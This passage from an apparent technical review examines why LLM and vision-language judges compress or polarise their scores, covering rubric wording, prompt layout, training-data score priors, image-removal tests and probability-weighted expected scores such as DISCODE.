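With so little information, a predictor that aims to minimise squared error should stay near the average. The formula from the previous section (correlation × human standard deviation) gives an ideal standard deviation of 0.24 × 1.43 = 0.34 for Qwen, less than half its actual 0.82. But a researcher who wants simulated viewers to vary as much as real ones needs a standard deviation of 1.43, and Qwen's ratings are much too narrow for that purpose.

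Qwen also made little use of the profiles. When Shrestha and colleagues shuffled them among the viewers, Qwen's agreement with people fell only from 0.14 to 0.12, while Gemini's fell from 0.14 to 0.02. A model that makes little use of the profiles will give similar ratings for every viewer of the same video, which narrows the spread of its ratings even if it has no bias against extreme scores. This explanation does not apply to judges of clocks or captions, because those tasks don't involve simulating a viewer.

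Narrow ratings are common when language models answer surveys in place of people. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) reviews studies of this kind and reports that when models are asked directly for a number, their ratings vary far less than people's. Adding personal profiles brought the answers closer to those of real groups, but the distributions were still too narrow.

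### Reasoning before a score

The evidence on reasoning in judges of quality comes mainly from Kumar and colleagues. With reasoning switched off, Phi-4 gave a 4 to 72% of the Polaris captions, and 37.5% of its scores fell within one point of the human label. On the subset of 924 captions that it scored with reasoning on, 60.5% of its scores fell within one point.

Kumar and colleagues do not give the share of 4s with reasoning on, but the higher share of scores within one point suggests that Phi-4 gave fewer 4s than it did without reasoning. By the earlier estimate, about two thirds of the Polaris captions have label 1 or 2, and a 4 is more than one point away from both. A judge that gives mostly 4s therefore cannot get 60% of its scores within one point unless the subset contains many more good captions than the full set. Running Phi-4 without reasoning on the same 924 captions would show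 whether the subset explains the higher figure. Even with reasoning, Phi-4's scores had little relation to caption quality.

LLaVA-Critic changed less when Kumar and colleagues asked it to analyse the image and the answer before scoring. Its correlation on MLLM-as-a-Judge rose from 0.38 to 0.40, and its mean absolute error fell from 1.06 to 1.03. Exact matches also fell, from 33.9% to 32.2%, so the analysis seems to have made some large errors smaller but turned a few exact matches into errors. The analysis also made the score-token probabilities less concentrated on one digit.

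### How much the rubric says

Sil, Karnam and colleagues (2026) varied the rubric in *How effective are VLMs in assisting humans in inferring the quality*. Nine vision-language models scored handwritten physics answers, which included diagrams, from 1 to 5 for how well the student understood a particular concept. One prompt gave no descriptions of the scores, a second described them in general terms, and a third described them for the specific concept, as the human raters' instructions did. A fourth combined the general descriptions with steps to follow.

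The table gives the earth mover's distance between the scores of six of these models and the human scores, so a lower number means a more human distribution:

| Judge | No descriptions | General | Concept-specific | General, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| InternLM | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Gemma | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Llama-Vision | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
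| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| LLaVA | 1.23 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.19 |

A rubric with general descriptions brought InternLM, Gemma and Llama-Vision closer to the human distribution. The concept-specific rubric, which matched what the human raters used, undid the improvement for InternLM and Gemma. Only Molmo gained much from it, but Molmo's individual scores got worse, with exact matches falling from 40% under the general rubric to 33%. A more detailed rubric is therefore worth testing on each judge, but it does not help all of them.

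The study's 895 scored items come from only six students and ten questions, so they are far from independent. The published results for the other three models are less useful. Granite, the smallest, mostly failed to follow the prompt. Pixtral and Qwen each have identical accuracy and error under two of the prompts, which suggests a copying mistake. Qwen's reported distance of 3.89 without descriptions is impossible, because the distance cannot exceed the root mean squared error, which was 1.83.

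Sil and colleagues report that every score LLaVA gave was either 1 or 5, an extreme case of polarisation. The prompt illustrated the required output format with two sample scores, 1 and 5, and they believe that LLaVA copied them. The other models saw the same samples but also used other scores. Replacing the samples with 2 and 4 would test the copying explanation directly.

The same mistake cannot explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash polarised its scores on MLLM-as-a-Judge. Kumar and colleagues used the letter X as a placeholder in their output format, so their prompt contained no sample score to copy.

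### Rubric order, score labels and reference answers

The best evidence on prompt layout comes from text-only judges. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had five language models score answers from 1 to 5, then changed the order of the rubric or replaced the digits with letter grades or Roman numerals.

On a benchmark of 2,780 answers, listing the rubric from 5 down to 1 changed 24% of GPT-4o's individual scores and 46% of those from Qwen3-8B, the smallest judge. Using letter grades changed 18% of GPT-4o's scores, and using Roman numerals changed 17%. Rerunning the original prompt might also have changed some of these scores, because hosted models can give different outputs for the same prompt even without random sampling.

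The overall score distributions changed much less, except for Qwen3-8B's. Scores rose for some answers and fell for others, and these changes largely cancelled out. With the original prompt, DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half the answers and Mistral-Small tended to give 4s. These tendencies mostly remained under the new layouts. If vision-language judges behave the same way, reordering the rubric is unlikely to correct a strong tendency to give 4s, although it may change which answers get them.

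Adding a scored reference answer had a much larger effect. Li and colleagues began their study after noticing that adding one example of a 4-point answer to the prompt of a judge for a financial assistant shifted the scores of unrelated answers. In their experiments, when the reference answer had a score from 1 to 4, several judges gave scores close to it. A reference answer with a score of 4 could therefore produce what looks like central tendency.

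A reference answer with a score of 5 did not pull scores towards 5 in the same way, and it gave the highest correlations with human scores. Adding it still changed 35% to 49% of individual scores, depending on the judge and the benchmark, so an auditor who adds one should not treat the new scores as being on the same scale as those from the old prompt.

### Changing one element at a time

The clock-drawing tests did not vary the scale, the score descriptions or the ban on explanations, so they could not detect a bias caused by any of these. A fuller test changes one element of the current prompt in each run and keeps the judge, items and decoding settings the same.

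| Change to the prompt | What it tests |
|---|---|
| None; run it again | How many scores change without any cause in the prompt |
| Replace sample scores in the output format with a placeholder | Whether the judge copies the samples |
| List the rubric from the highest score to the lowest | Whether the position of a description matters |
| Replace the digits with letters | Whether the judge favours a digit, such as 4, or a level of quality |
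| Remove the descriptions of the scores, or use the exact ones that people had | Whether the judge and the people understand the scores differently |
| Change the role, keeping the criteria | Whether the role makes the judge cautious or severe |
| Add scored examples in equal numbers | Whether the judge lacks the people's standard |
| Keep the number of examples but take most from one or two scores | Whether the judge copies how often each score appears |
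| Ask for an analysis before the score, or drop that request | Whether reasoning changes the use of the scale |
| Ask for a verdict in words and convert it to a score afterwards | Whether the request for a number narrows the scores |

The last change follows the approach that *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* describes for simulated surveys. The auditor has to choose the rule for converting words into scores before seeing the results, because a rule chosen afterwards could itself create the desired distribution.

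For each run, the auditor calculates the mean shift, the spread ratio, the share of end scores, the slope and the correlation with the human labels. If the spread ratio moves towards 1 while the correlation stays the same, the new prompt has changed how the judge uses the scale but not how well its scores track quality. If the correlation also rises, the judge has probably become better at telling the items apart too.

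Scoring the same items with each prompt makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a new prompt moves 15% of the items from an end score to an inner one and 5% the other way, so the share of end scores falls by 10 percentage points. The 95% interval around that change is about 6 points either way if both runs use the same 200 items, and about 9 if each prompt is tested on a separate sample of 200.

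Testing ten variants makes it more likely that one will appear to be an improvement by chance, so the auditor should choose the best prompt on one half of the labelled items and report its results on the other half. The auditor should also test combinations of variants separately, because an example that helps a judge that scores without reasoning may not help one that reasons first.

A further test would help settle whether caution explains GPT-5's scores for the clock drawings. It would present GPT-5 with a drawing that deserves a four beside one that deserves a five and ask which is better. If GPT-5 chose the five only about half the time, it could not distinguish the two, and encouraging it to use the top score would not help. If it usually chose the five, the fault would lie in how it converts its assessment of a drawing into a score.

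## Tracing the bias to training data

Kumar and colleagues and Li and colleagues found that judges can favour different scores even when they receive the same prompt and items. Such differences must come largely from the models, most likely from what each model learned in training. Two teams have suggested how training might produce them, but neither has tested its suggestion.

Kumar and colleagues write that Phi-4's preference for 4 is "likely inherited" from its instruction-tuning distribution. On this account, those training examples contained more 4s than other scores, so Phi-4 learned to give a 4 when the right score was unclear. Their evidence is the confusion matrix. They did not count the scores in Phi-4's training data or compare the model with an earlier version.

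Zhang and colleagues point to preference training, in which developers adjust a model to write the responses people prefer. They suggest that GPT-5 and the other clock judges learned to avoid extreme scores from human raters, who tend to avoid them too. But in preference training, people often just choose the better of two responses, so they have no extreme scores to avoid. Models could still learn the habit if people read model-written evaluations and preferred the moderate ones, but Zhang and colleagues offer no evidence that they do. Google also uses human preferences to train its Gemini models, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash overused the extremes.

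Zhang and colleagues also consider an uneven mix of scores in the pretraining data. They doubt that this fully explains the bias, because GPT-5 was never shown the NHATS score distribution, and because the bias persisted on a balanced test set and after they added examples of every score. These observations make the NHATS label mix an unlikely cause, but they don't rule out a bias learned from other training data, which would show up just as clearly on a balanced test set.

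### How a score prior turns a 1 into a 4

Both suggestions imply that training gave the judge a score prior. Bayes' rule describes how a prior combines with what the judge finds in an item:

probability of a score ∝ score prior × evidence for that score

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The evidence for a score is how likely an item like this one would be if the item deserved that score. The formula is a useful approximation of how a language model behaves, although the model doesn't carry out the multiplication as a separate step.

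Suppose a judge's prior is 5% for score 1 and 50% for score 4, and the flaws in a bad answer favour a 1 over a 4 by five to one. Leaving the other scores aside:

- score 1: 0.05 × 5 = 0.25
- score 4: 0.50 × 1 = 0.50

The judge gives a 4 even though it detected the flaws, because its prior favours 4 over 1 by ten to one. It would give a 1 only if the evidence favoured 1 by more than ten to one. With equal priors, any evidence favouring 1 would be enough.

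This prior would be sensible if half of all answers deserved a 4 and one in twenty deserved a 1. It biases the judge's scores on items with a different mix of quality, such as the Polaris captions.

A judge's scores can be much more lopsided than its prior. Under greedy decoding, a judge that gets no information from the items always outputs the score with the highest prior. If 4 had a prior of 31%, its share of the human labels in MLLM-as-a-Judge, and every other score had a lower prior, this judge would give every item a 4. Without reasoning, Phi-4 gave 4s for 72% of its scores on Polaris, but a modest surplus of 4s in its training data could have been enough to produce that share.

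### When a judge counts the same evidence twice

The formula can also produce polarisation if it includes a weight, *w*, for the evidence:

probability of a score ∝ score prior × evidence^*w*

At *w* = 1 the judge gives the evidence its proper weight, and at *w* = 0 it ignores the item and relies on its prior. Above 1, it gives the evidence too much weight. At *w* = 2, for example, it counts each piece of evidence twice.

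In this invented example, the prior favours a score of 3 and the answer is slightly worse than average. The evidence supports each score 1.5 times as strongly as the score above it.

| Score | Prior | Evidence | Probability, counted once | Probability, counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5.06 | 20% | 35% |
| 2 | 20% | 3.38 | 27% | 31% |
| 3 | 40% | 2.25 | 36% | 27% |
| 4 | 20% | 1.50 | 12% | 6% |
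| 5 | 10% | 1.00 | 4% | 1% |

A judge gives a worse-than-average answer a 3 if it counts the evidence once and a 1 if it counts the evidence twice. For an answer that is better than average by the same amount, counting the evidence twice would raise the score from 3 to 5.

Double counting could easily happen. Kumar and colleagues prompt the judge to weigh relevance, accuracy, comprehensiveness, creativity and granularity. If the judge flags one number in an answer as misread from a chart, it might mark the answer down for accuracy, then again for relevance and comprehensiveness, counting the same error three times.

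Kumar and colleagues link Gemini's polarisation to its confidence. Gemini gave a single score a probability above 0.99 on 83% of the answers. Overweighting evidence would produce this kind of confidence, but Phi-4 was equally confident on 43% of the answers and its scores still clustered at 4. A judge that has just written "this answer is good" will also be confident about the score that follows, whatever led it to that verdict.

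Gemini might instead have a prior that favours 1 and 5, which would polarise its scores even if it weighted the evidence properly. Its confusion matrix is consistent with both explanations.

### What specialised judges learned from

Developers of general models seldom publish their instruction-tuning data, but teams that build specialised judges often do, so researchers can compare a specialised judge's training data with the scores it gives.

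Lee and colleagues trained Prometheus-Vision on the Perception Collection. They wrote 50 rubrics by hand and had GPT-4V expand them to 15,000, then write two instructions for each rubric. For every instruction, GPT-4V also wrote five responses, one intended to deserve each score from 1 to 5. The collection therefore has 150,000 responses, with 30,000 at each score. If judges learn how common each score is in their training data, Prometheus-Vision should not favour any score.

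Prometheus-Vision's later behaviour fits this prediction only loosely. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) had 26 models score answers to questions about images, on a scale from 1 to 10. The scores of the two Prometheus-Vision models varied most from item to item, with variances of 10.3 and 10.6 against an average of 6.1. A judge that used all ten scores equally often would have a variance of 8.25. A judge that used only five evenly spaced scores from 1 to 10, equally often, would have a variance of about 10, close to that of the Prometheus-Vision models.

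But some of that spread is noise, because Prometheus-Vision's scores also changed the most when the team repeated the test. Gemini 3 Pro had a variance of 9.3, so a wide spread isn't unique to Prometheus-Vision. The benchmark has no human scores for these answers, so nobody can calculate a spread ratio from it.

Training on equal numbers of each score can also bias a judge. In MLLM-as-a-Judge, people gave 11% of the answers a score of 1, so a judge trained on a mix with 20% would tend to give too many 1s. The bad responses that GPT-4V wrote on request may also be more obviously bad than the mistakes models actually make. A judge trained on them could learn to treat small flaws as strong evidence, which would push its scores towards the ends of the scale.

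LLaVA-Critic learned from a more varied set. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLaVA-Critic*, collected 72,782 scored examples and about 40,000 comparisons between two responses. GPT-4o wrote the scores and the reasons for them, using evaluation prompts from seven benchmarks. The published breakdown of the scored examples is by prompt and image source rather than by score:

| Benchmark that supplied the prompt | Scored examples |
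|---|---|
| LLaVA-in-the-Wild | 17,500 |
| LLaVA-Wilder | about 16,600 |
| WildVision-Bench | 14,000 |
| MM-Vet | 9,300 |
| MMHal-Bench | 7,600 |
| ImageDC | 5,300 |
| RefoMB | 2,500 |

The figure for LLaVA-Wilder is the total minus the other figures. Xiong and colleagues released the data, so an auditor can count how often each score occurs. The count has to be separate for each prompt because the scales differ. One example in the paper ends with a score of 85, and it is hard to say how a surplus of 85s would affect a judge that later scores from 1 to 5.

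LLaVA-Critic's most common score varies between benchmarks. It was 4 on MLLM-as-a-Judge but 1 on Polaris, where the model gave a 1 to about two thirds of the captions, assuming the label mix estimated earlier. Whatever prior the model has, clear evidence can overcome it. Its leniency on MLLM-as-a-Judge may come from GPT-4o, whose scores it was trained to reproduce, but checking this would require comparing GPT-4o's scores with human scores on the training examples.

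A shared base model allows a more direct comparison of the two training sets. Xiong and colleagues also trained a version of their judge, LLaVA-Critic, from LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model Lee and colleagues used for the smaller Prometheus-Vision. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, the correlation with human scores was 0.16 for LLaVA-1.5-7B itself, 0.21 for Prometheus-Vision and 0.23 for this version of LLaVA-Critic. Confusion matrices for the two judges on the same answers would show whether the one trained on an even mix uses the scale more evenly, which the published correlations can't show.

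### Experiments that change the training

No published experiment appears to vary the mix of scores in a vision-language judge's training data and measure the effect on its scoring bias. The nearest evidence is a comparison of LLaVA-Critic with LLaVA-OneVision, the model it was trained from. Xiong and colleagues found that LLaVA-OneVision often repeated the same verdict, such as "Tie" on WildVision-Bench or the top score of 6 on MMHal-Bench. LLaVA-Critic spread its scores more widely and matched GPT-4o's distribution much more closely.

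This shows that training can remove a strong preference for one score. It doesn't test the explanation that Kumar and colleagues propose, because LLaVA-OneVision had already gone through instruction tuning. The training also changed two things at once, teaching the model both which scores are common and how to recognise a good answer. Xiong and colleagues trained versions of the 7B judge on parts of the data, which helps to separate the two:

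| Training data | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| None (LLaVA-OneVision-7B) | 0.151 |
| Comparisons only | 0.249 |
| Scored examples only | 0.311 |
| Both | 0.314 |

These are averages over the task categories of MLLM-as-a-Judge. The comparisons contain no scores on a scale, so they can't teach a judge how often to give a 4, but they still produced 60% of the total gain in correlation. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from the judge recognising quality better, which gives it stronger evidence to weigh against its prior.

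Experiments on text judges bear more directly on the hypothesis. *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model* (2025) describes a judge called Themis. About 56% of the records used to fine-tune it had a score of 4. When the developers removed some of these records to balance the data, the judge favoured a single score less strongly and its average error fell. If the scale had five levels and the other four shared the remaining 44% equally, each would have had 11%. By the formula, the judge would then have chosen one of them over 4 only if the evidence favoured it by more than five to one.

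The same thing can happen with verdicts that aren't numbers. *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025), which describes a recommender system built on language models, reports that its judges favoured the most common class in their training data. The developers rebalanced the data to correct this.

Rebalancing the training scores doesn't always work. *GroUSE* (2024), which presents a benchmark for judges of answers based on source documents, fine-tuned the language model Llama 3 8B on scores written by GPT-4. GPT-4 had given too many 1s and 5s for completeness, so the paper then trained a second judge on the best-balanced set of 1,400 answers from a pool of about 4,000. The two judges scored almost alike, and the second still gave few intermediate scores, so its polarisation must have had some cause besides the surplus of 1s and 5s. Llama 3 may already have favoured extreme scores, or the difference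 between a 2 and a 3 may have been too hard to learn from 1,400 examples.

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that prompt examples skewed towards acceptance made a judge more lenient, while an equal skew towards rejection had no matching effect. Skewed training examples may also affect a judge more in one direction than the other.

*Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares text models before and after alignment, the training that makes a pretrained model follow instructions and suit human preferences. The aligned models concentrated their scores too heavily on a few values. This is the best support so far for the idea that something after pretraining causes bunching. The comparison doesn't show whether instruction tuning or preference training is responsible, because the models' developers don't disclose all their alignment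 data and methods.

The Perception Collection would allow a direct experiment on a vision-language judge. One could train three copies of LLaVA-1.5 on about 53,600 responses each:

| Copy | 1s | 2s | 3s | 4s | 5s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 10,720 | 10,720 | 10,720 | 10,720 | 10,720 |
| Mostly 4s | 5,900 | 5,900 | 5,900 | 30,000 | 5,900 |
| Mostly ends | 20,000 | 4,530 | 4,530 | 4,530 | 20,000 |

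The second copy has the same 56% share of 4s as the original Themis data. All three copies would score the same human-labelled answers with the same prompt. If judges learn their prior from the training mix, the second copy should give more 4s than the first, especially to answers that are hard to assess, and the third should give more 1s and 5s. If the three score distributions hardly differed, the training mix would be a poor explanation for either bias, at least at this stage of training.

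### How judges score without the picture

People who can't retrain a judge can still remove evidence and see how its scores change. Lee, Park and Im did this with 1,804 items, replacing the image with a black one, replacing it with one from an unrelated item, or removing both the image and the question. A sound judge should give a lower score in each case, because the remaining input isn't enough to confirm that the answer is right.

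They measured the drop as a share of the largest drop possible. If the original score is *y* and the new one is *ŷ*, the measure for one item is:

(*y* − *ŷ*) / (*y* − 1)

A fall from 9 to 7 counts as 2/8, or 0.25, and a fall to 1 counts as 1. A rise counts as 0, and items that scored 1 to begin with are left out. These are the averages for some of the judges:

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | No image or question |
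|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Prometheus-Vision-13B | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| All judges | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Most judges barely lowered their scores when the image was black. They were far better at detecting an unrelated question, lowering their scores by 0.98 on average, so they do check whether an answer fits the text. Larger models weren't always better, as the two versions of LLaVA-Critic show. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and Gemini 3 Pro's results suggest that the best current judges may make more use of the image.

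Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, tested judges that choose the better of two answers. Removing the image lowered the judges' agreement with human choices by less than 3 percentage points on MLLM-as-a-Judge and less than 5 on VL-RewardBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 66.9% to 64.9% on MLLM-as-a-Judge, and LLaVA-1.6-34B scored one point higher without the image.

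The drops are small partly because of the benchmark. People preferred the more informative answer in 68% of the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs, so a judge can do well by choosing the answer with more detail. When Zou and colleagues rebalanced the pairs so that this rule worked only half the time, the judges' accuracy fell to about 55%, even with the image. A judge would often answer the question correctly when asked directly, but then choose a more detailed response that contradicted its own answer.

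The two studies use different measures, and Gemini 2.5 Flash seems to respond to a missing image in only one of them. A judge that takes three points off every answer when the image is missing gets a high value on Lee, Park and Im's measure, but its choices between pairs of answers stay the same. An auditor worried about scoring bias should therefore test scores rather than choices.

A judge that neglects the image has less evidence to counter a score prior, so the prior can influence the score more. But this neglect doesn't prove that the prior decides the score. A judge given a black image can still read the answer, and may give it an 8 because it is fluent and detailed.

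### Finding the score a judge falls back on

An auditor can look for the prior by removing the evidence in stages and recording the full distribution of scores at each stage. The average drop alone doesn't show whether the scores ended up at 1 or at 4.

| Version of the item | Evidence left |
|---|---|
| Original | Image, question and answer |
| Image from another item | Question and answer, with an image that doesn't match |
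| Black image | Question and answer |
| Black image, no question | Answer only |
| Black image, no question, "[answer]" in place of the answer | Only the prompt and rubric |

If Phi-4 gives more 4s as evidence is removed, it probably has a prior that favours 4. If its scores hardly change until the answer is removed, it was mostly scoring the text. If Gemini's scores move away from 1 and 5 as evidence is removed, that would suggest it overweights evidence. If it still gives both 1s and 5s when only the prompt is left, its prior is the more likely cause.

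In these tests, a score of 1 may be the judge's default or a reasonable verdict on an answer that nothing supports. Allowing the judge to reply "N/A" helps to separate the two. Lee, Park and Im gave three judges this option, and they used it on 17% (GPT-5 mini), 26% (Qwen3-VL-8B) and 6.5% (LLaVA-Critic-7B) of the items. They report that the overall results changed little. But on the tests with missing inputs, excluding the "N/A" items reduced LLaVA-Critic's average drop from 0.31 to 0.18, so the scores it did give were even less sensitive to the missing inputs than the original test suggested.

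With greedy decoding, the last version of the item shows only the judge's most likely score. Sampling a few hundred scores with ordinary randomness would show roughly how likely that score is. Trying several placeholders would also help, because a judge might treat "[answer]" as a very bad answer.

The auditor should keep the real prompt and rubric throughout, because the number a judge favours outside a task may not be the score it favours within it. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) measures a text judge's preference for each number by having it generate random numbers, then corrects its scores for that preference. On one task, most of the judges gave a 3 to most items, although they had shown little preference for 3 when generating random numbers. The correction raised the probability of a 3 even further.

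Even a clear default of 4 would not show which stage of training produced it. To find out, someone would have to run the same test on versions of one model saved after pretraining, instruction tuning and preference training. If the 4s first appeared after instruction tuning, Kumar and colleagues would probably be right about Phi-4. If the model began to avoid the ends of the scale only after preference training, that would support Zhang and colleagues.

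## Using token probabilities instead of the written digit

A judge computes a probability for every score before it writes one, and the written digit shows only which score was most probable. Anyone with access to these probabilities can use them to compute a weighted average of the scores, without retraining the judge or changing its prompt. This average usually ranks items better than the written digit does, but it does much less to correct a scoring bias. When the judge puts nearly all its probability on one digit, the average is almost the same as that digit.

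### From the most probable digit to the expected score

The expected score weights every score by its probability:

expected score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5)

Four invented answers show the difference:

| Answer | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Written digit | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 5 | 3.80 |
| B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 5 | 4.88 |
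| C | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 4 | 3.58 |
| D | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 4 | 4.28 |

For answer A, the expected score is 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.45 + 0.80 + 2.25 = 3.80. The judge writes a 5 because that is the most likely single score, although more than half of the probability lies on lower scores. Answers A and B tie if we use the written digit, but their expected scores are more than a point apart. *TrustJudge* (2025) states as a theorem that picking the most probable score can give two distributions the same score even when their averages differ.

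The five digits may not hold all the probability, since the model could also write a word at that point. Dividing the weighted sum by the digits' total probability corrects for this. The total is also a useful check, because a low value would mean that the judge was likely to write something other than a score. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), which told a text judge to reply with a single digit, the total never fell below 0.9997.

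Scores above 9 cause a different problem, because most models have no single token for "10". *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (Licht, 2025) therefore had models rate speakers' emotional arousal in videos from 1 to 9, although the human raters had used 0 to 10. It used expected scores to avoid the bunching in ratings that models write directly. On studio recordings of actors, the best models were nearly as reliable as human raters. On recordings from the Canadian parliament, every model's scores correlated at best moderately with human ratings, and averaging cannot add information that the model did not pick up from the video.

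### What averaging leaves in place

A score prior changes the token probabilities, so it also changes the average score computed from them. In the earlier example, where a prior turns a 1 into a 4, the probabilities are one third for score 1 and two thirds for score 4, so the expected score is 3.0. With equal priors, it would be 1.5. Averaging therefore moves the score from 4 to 3, less than half of the way to 1.5.

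The expected score is at most 5 when the judge writes a 5 and at least 1 when it writes a 1, so using it can narrow a polarised judge's scores, which moves them in the right direction. For a judge with central tendency, expected scores are easier to rank but stay in the same part of the scale, as with answers C and D. Stretching them to match the spread of human scores requires human labels.

How far the scores move at all depends on how confident the judge is. Kumar and colleagues counted how often each judge put nearly all its probability on one digit:

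| Judge | Over 99% on one digit | Over 99.9% on one digit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.0% | 77.4% |
| Phi-4 | 43.0% | 16.9% |
| LLaVA-Critic | 25.6% | 6.6% |
| LLaVA-Critic, no analysis before the score | 51.4% | 33.2% |

If one digit has 99% of the probability, the others share 1%, and none of them is more than four points away, so the expected score is within 0.04 points of the written digit. Averaging therefore can't remove Gemini's polarisation. Gemini gave 62% of the answers a 1 or a 5, and it put over 99% of the probability on one digit for all but 17% of the answers. Even if that 17% all received a 1 or a 5, at least 45% of the answers have an expected score within 0.04 points of 1 or 5, while people gave a 1 or a 5 to only 34%.

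Gemini is also more confident than it is accurate. It matched the human label on 32% of the answers. Even if all of those matches were among the answers where it gave one digit a probability above 99%, it would have matched the label on only 39% of that group. Label noise accounts for part of the gap, since a second person wouldn't match every label either. But a score-token probability is only the chance that the judge will write that digit, not the chance that a person would agree with it.

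The tiny probabilities on the other digits may still help with ranking, because they separate a score of 4.999 from one of 4.97, both of which would be written as 5. Kumar and colleagues argue that it matters whether the second most likely digit is next to the most likely one or far from it. They point out that Gemini had the narrowest prediction intervals of the three judges when they built the intervals from log probabilities. But Gemini's written scores also had the highest correlation with the human labels, which alone could explain the narrow intervals.

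### The expected score in text judges

The most thorough comparison, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025), used text judges and two benchmarks of paired responses in which one response is known to be better. It prompted the judges in several ways, such as asking them to score each response separately or both together. The expected value of the score beat the most probable score in 92 of 120 comparisons.

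These are the percentages of correct choices on one of the benchmarks, RewardBench, when the judges scored each response separately on a scale from 1 to 9. A tie counts as half a correct choice.

| Judge | Written digit, reasoning first | Expected score, reasoning first | Written digit, no reasoning | Expected score, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 79.3 |
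| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 63.8 | 62.7 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 64.6 | 66.0 | 75.2 |

Most of the expected score's advantage comes from breaking ties. Without reasoning, GPT-4o wrote the same score for both responses in 17% of the pairs, and Llama in 35%. The expected score picked the better response in 72% and 69% of those ties. Since a tie already earns half a point, this adds about 4 percentage points to GPT-4o's accuracy and 7 to Llama's, which is nearly the whole difference in the table. Rounding the expected score to a whole number brings back many of the ties and lowers accuracy from 88.0% to 85.2% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 75.0% for Llama.

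Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that expected scores usually do better than written ones, measured here by rank correlation with human scores. Both studies measure ordering rather than how close the expected score is to the number a person would give, so an auditor has to recalculate the mean shift and spread ratio for the new scores.

### Does reasoning first help?

When Wang and colleagues used the expected value of the score, judges that didn't reason before scoring did better in 30 of 40 comparisons. Removing the reasoning raised average accuracy by 6.5 points with expected values but only 1.4 points with written digits.

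Wang and colleagues attribute this to the spread of the probabilities, which narrows when the judge reasons to one conclusion before scoring. On the 9-point scale, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score probabilities for a RewardBench response averaged 0.8 points without reasoning and 0.3 points with it.

LLaVA-Critic, by contrast, became less certain when Kumar and colleagues asked it to analyse the image and the answer first. The share of answers for which it put over 99% of the probability on one digit fell from 51% to 26%, and the rank correlation of its scores with the human labels rose from 0.31 to 0.36. This may be because it was trained on scores accompanied by written reasons, so it may do worse when asked for a score alone. The share of answers above 99% and the average standard deviation can also disagree as measures of confidence. If a judge is certain about half of the items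 but splits its probability between 1 and 5 on the rest, many of its answers have over 99% on one digit, yet its average standard deviation is large.

An auditor can settle the question for a particular judge by running both prompts on the same labelled items. The comparison should include expected scores, because comparing only the written digits would have missed most of the effect that Wang and colleagues found.

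### DISCODE: averaging with a bell-shaped prior

Plain averaging can also be skewed by small amounts of probability on the wrong digits. Inoue, Goto and colleagues (2026), in *DISCODE*, found that the vision-language model LLaVA-Next often gives the digit 0 too much probability, which lowers the average for good captions. Their method, DISCODE, reduces the weight of digits far from the one the judge wrote.

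The judge rates a caption from 0.0 to 1.0, and DISCODE adjusts the first digit after the decimal point:

1. The judge writes a raw score, say 0.8. The program reads the probabilities of the digits 0 to 9 at the place of the 8.
2. It centres a bell curve, *q*, on the raw digit: *q*(*x*) ∝ exp(−(*x* − 8)² / 2).
3. It looks for a new distribution that is close both to the judge's probabilities, *p*, and to the bell curve. A parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance.
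4. It averages the new distribution and puts the result after the decimal point.

Solving step 3 numerically for every caption would be slow, so Inoue and colleagues derived a closed-form solution. They write it as a change to the weights of the model's last layer, but it amounts to this:

new probability ∝ *p*^(1/α) × *q*^((1 − α)/α)

At α = 0.5, this is simply *p*² × *q*. In the following invented example, the judge puts a misplaced 10% on the digit 0:

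| Digit | Judge's probability | Bell curve | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.00 | 0% |
| 6 | 5% | 0.14 | 0.2% |
| 7 | 20% | 0.61 | 10.9% |
| 8 | 40% | 1.00 | 71.9% |
| 9 | 25% | 0.61 | 17.0% |
| Average digit | 7.15 | | 8.06 |

The caption's score rises from about 0.72 to 0.81. Deleting the 0 and averaging the rest would have raised it to 0.79, so most of the correction in this case comes from removing one bad digit.

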